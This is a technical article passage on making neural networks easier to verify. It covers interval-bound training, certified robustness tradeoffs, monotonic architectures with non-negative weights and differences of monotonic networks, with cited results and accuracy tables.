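Training can also make the problem easier to solve. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) penalises the total width of the interval bounds on all hidden units over the whole input box. Narrower bounds bring lᵢ and uᵢ closer to zero, which tightens the two inequalities. Computing the bounds adds one forward pass to each training step. A second penalty discourages uncertain gates, because a unit with a certain gate needs no whole-number variable. A third penalises the gap between the solver's relaxed problem and the true one. Together, these penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude, while accuracy stayed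 competitive. Tsay's solver searched for the best input to a network rather than for a negative slope, but the gates enter both problems in much the same way, so the penalties would probably help here too.

### Putting the enclosure into the loss

Interval bounds are computed using sums, products and maxima, so a program can differentiate them with respect to the weights, as it does an ordinary prediction. Training can then tighten the bounds directly. Gowal and colleagues introduced this method, called interval bound propagation (IBP) training, for image classifiers in 2018.

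The program forms a box around each training image in which every pixel may change by up to ε. It bounds the difference between the correct class's score and each of the other scores, then computes the loss at the worst values the bounds allow. If the correct class still has the highest score at those values, the bounds prove that the network classifies every image in the box correctly. To keep training stable, the program starts with the ordinary loss and a tiny ε, then increases both ε and the weight on the worst-case loss.

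According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading methods for training provably robust networks are based on interval bound propagation. The bounds start out loose, but training tightens them. As an earlier section reported, networks trained this way had enclosures close to their exact ranges.

For monotonicity, a natural penalty is max(0, −L)², where L is the lower end of the slope's enclosure. In the two-unit network, L is −1. Training could raise L to 0 by changing the output weight of −1 to 0. It could also increase the constant in the first unit from 0.5 to 1, so that the unit's input is never negative on [−1, 1] and its gate is always open. The slope's enclosure would then be 2 − [0, 1] = [1, 2]. Both changes alter a function that was already monotonic, so this penalty can reduce accuracy even when there is no violation to correct.

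Gradient descent on this penalty would find only the first change. The gate's interval stays at [0, 1] until the kink leaves the box, so a small increase in the constant does not affect L. A penalty on uncertain gates, like Tsay's, could lead gradient descent to increase the constant.

In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues put interval bounds on slopes into the loss for a different purpose. They wanted to stop image classifiers from relying on irrelevant details, such as a hospital's tag on a chest X-ray. Annotations marked the irrelevant pixels in each training image. The program bounded the slopes with respect to those pixels as they varied, and penalised the greatest distance the bounds allowed from the slopes at the original image.

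On handwritten digits with a planted shortcut, the new method reduced the average width of the slope enclosures from about 500 to 0.93, and on skin images from about 6,700 to 1.3. It also raised accuracy on the group of digit images that each classifier handled worst, from 22.4% with ordinary training to 94.7%.

Ghitu and colleagues also tried a version that used slopes at random points instead of bounds. The average width was 2.1 on the digits but about 3,800 on the skin images. A penalty at sampled points may produce a network whose slopes look fine but which interval arithmetic cannot certify. Such a network needs a stronger verifier, which is why Liu and colleagues paired their penalty with an exact solver.

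None of these experiments tested monotonicity. The boxes also covered only changes to irrelevant pixels around each training image, not a whole input domain.

### What provability costs in accuracy

A network trained on its bounds usually predicts less accurately, so the developer has to balance ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right answer throughout the box. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that earlier studies obscured this tradeoff by reporting one setting per method. They used an automated search to find each method's best combinations of the two.

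The table shows some of the combinations they found on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ε of 2/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 0.8% of its full range in either direction, and an ε of 8/255 by up to 3.1%.

| Method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP training | 71.4% | 55.5% | 52.6% | 35.1% |
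| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 55.3% | 34.5% |

SABR bounds the outputs only over a smaller box around an input chosen to cause a mistake. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss at such an input. Neither loss is a guaranteed bound on the worst case, but neither needs to be, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

Both newer methods are clearly better than the original on the smaller boxes. On the larger ones, the original certifies about as many images as they do, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled. The figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability. When they tuned on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

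Even the larger boxes are tiny compared with a whole input domain. Widening ε until one box covers the domain would probably ruin the accuracy of an image classifier. A function of a few sensor readings is easier because the final check can split the domain into small boxes. The developer can train on small boxes scattered over the domain and certify the finished network on boxes of similar size.

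### Weights that cannot be negative

If all of a network's weights are nonnegative and its activation functions are nondecreasing, its output never decreases when an input increases. Checking such a network for this property only requires confirming that no weight is negative. If the output should decrease as a particular input increases, the developer negates that input before passing it to the network.

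The guarantee even survives rounding. Rounding to the nearest number never reverses the order of two numbers, so a device that carries out the operations in a fixed order also computes a function that never falls. (Its version of the activation function must never fall either, which is certain for ReLU but not for every library's tanh.)

Non-negative weights make a network less flexible. Liu and colleagues point out that a ReLU network with such weights is always convex. It therefore cannot represent an effect with diminishing returns, such as min(x, 1). Adding concave units of the form −ReLU(−z) solves this problem, since min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) divide their hidden units equally between ReLU, −ReLU(−z) and tanh.

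Networks whose weights must be non-negative can also be awkward to train. One method is to periodically reset negative weights to zero. When Fingerhut and colleagues tried this, about a third of the weights ended up at exactly zero, and R², the share of the variation that the network explains, fell from 0.98 to 0.76. They therefore trained unrestricted weights and used the absolute values of those weights in the network.

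Other monotonic architectures take maxima and minima. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes one in which each branch takes the largest of several weighted sums with non-negative weights and passes it through a small monotonic network. The output is the smallest branch result. The paper proves that these networks are always monotonic and can approximate monotonic functions in general, but such a proof does not show that training will find a good approximation. Liu and colleagues say that an older min-max design with a similar guarantee works poorly in practice, although in their tests on COMPAS and the loan data it was at most one percentage point behind their method.

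The monotonicity requirement often covers only some of the inputs. Suppose f must increase in x but may rise or fall with y, and its slope in y never drops below −K. Then f(x, y) + Ky increases in both inputs, so a monotonic network can represent it. Subtracting Ky from that network's output gives f and leaves the slope in x unchanged.

### Subtracting one monotonic network from another

Fingerhut and colleagues subtract a whole network instead of a straight line. Their architecture is Φ = Φ₊ − Φ₋, where Φ₊ and Φ₋ are both monotonic networks with non-negative weights. The difference can rise and fall, so this design does not enforce monotonicity. Its purpose is to make the output easy to bound. If p is the corner of the box where every input is lowest and q the corner where every input is highest, the output must lie in

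[Φ₊(p) − Φ₋(q), Φ₊(q) − Φ₋(p)].

This takes one evaluation of each network at each corner. Interval bound propagation gives the same enclosure, because with non-negative weights each lower bound is computed only from other lower bounds, and likewise for the upper bounds.

The width of the enclosure depends on how the computation is divided between the two networks. Fingerhut and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − |x − 1|, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on [0, 2].

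| Φ₊ | Φ₋ | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 · max(x − 1, 0) | [0 − 2, 2 − 0] = [−2, 2] |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] |

In the first row, Φ₊ keeps rising after x = 1, so Φ₋ has to cancel that rise as well as produce the fall. In the second row, Φ₊ produces only the rise and Φ₋ only the fall.

The second enclosure is twice as wide as the image, [0, 1], but no other choice of Φ₊ and Φ₋ gives a narrower one. Between any two points, f changes by at most the rise in Φ₊ plus the rise in Φ₋. Over the whole interval, these rises add up to the width of the enclosure, so the width must be at least the total of all the rises and falls of f, which is 1 + 1 = 2 here. Fingerhut and colleagues prove the same lower bound for functions of several inputs, where the total is the largest one found along any sequence of points in which no input decreases. They also prove that some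 pair of monotonic functions always achieves this bound.

Splitting the box helps when the pair is good. If the program splits [0, 2] at 1, the second pair gives exactly [0, 1] on both halves, while the first pair still gives [−1, 2] on [1, 2].

Fingerhut and colleagues penalize wide enclosures by adding the enclosure's width, multiplied by a weight β, to the training loss. They tested this on the function sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x and on a model of two connected tanks. With β = 0.05, the enclosures came within 0.5% of the lower bound on average, and R² was 0.988 and 0.999. Without the penalty, the enclosures were more than 80% wider than the sampled range. With β = 1, R² fell to 0.94 and 0.86.

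These results are for small boxes, on which the functions mostly only rise or only fall. Over its whole domain, [−3, 3], the sine function above has a range about 2.07 wide, but its rises and falls add up to about 4.05. Unless the program splits the domain, any enclosure of this kind would therefore be nearly twice as wide as the range, even with perfect training.

Fingerhut and colleagues also compared their bounds with those of α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that searches for the best straight-line bounds. On eight-layer networks trained without the width penalty, their enclosure was 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's, but it took 0.2 milliseconds to compute instead of 4.3 seconds. With only two layers, their enclosure was about 3.6 times as wide as the sampled range, while α-CROWN's was almost exact.

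The next table gives the accuracy of the architecture without the width penalty, alongside an unrestricted network of about the same size. The pendulum and tank networks predict how the system's state changes in one time step.

| Task | Layers | R², unrestricted | R², difference of monotonic networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine function | 2 | 0.9837 | 0.9858 |
| Sine function | 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9895 |
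| Sine function | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9964 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.9942 | 0.9878 |
| Pendulum | 8 | 0.9931 | 0.9868 |
| Tanks | 3 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |
| Tanks | 8 | 0.9985 | 0.9984 |

Fingerhut and colleagues describe the accuracy as high, since R² never falls by more than 0.011. But the share of variance left unexplained doubles for the pendulum, from about 0.6% to 1.2%, and grows roughly fiftyfold for the four-layer sine network, from 0.02% to about 1%. Whether these increases matter depends on how precise the predictions have to be.

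### Choosing between them

If the developer can still choose the architecture, building monotonicity into it is usually the best option. This needs no solver, and the guarantee still holds after retraining, whereas a certificate for a trained network no longer applies once its weights change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by bounding a network's behaviour over a region of weights, so that updates within the region keep a required level of performance. An output range is even easier to build in, by clipping the output to the permitted interval.

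Penalising violations and then verifying the network makes more sense than using a monotonic network when the architecture is already fixed or a monotonic network fits the data poorly. It is most practical for small networks with few inputs. If only tiny violations remain after training with the penalty, a slightly larger margin in the penalty may remove them.

Training on the enclosure suits requirements over small boxes, such as keeping a prediction stable when a sensor reading is slightly off. It also suits systems that must recompute bounds while running, because a network with tight interval bounds needs no slow verifier. For regression in such systems, the difference of two monotonic networks is worth trying first, if the network is deep enough and the loss of accuracy is acceptable.
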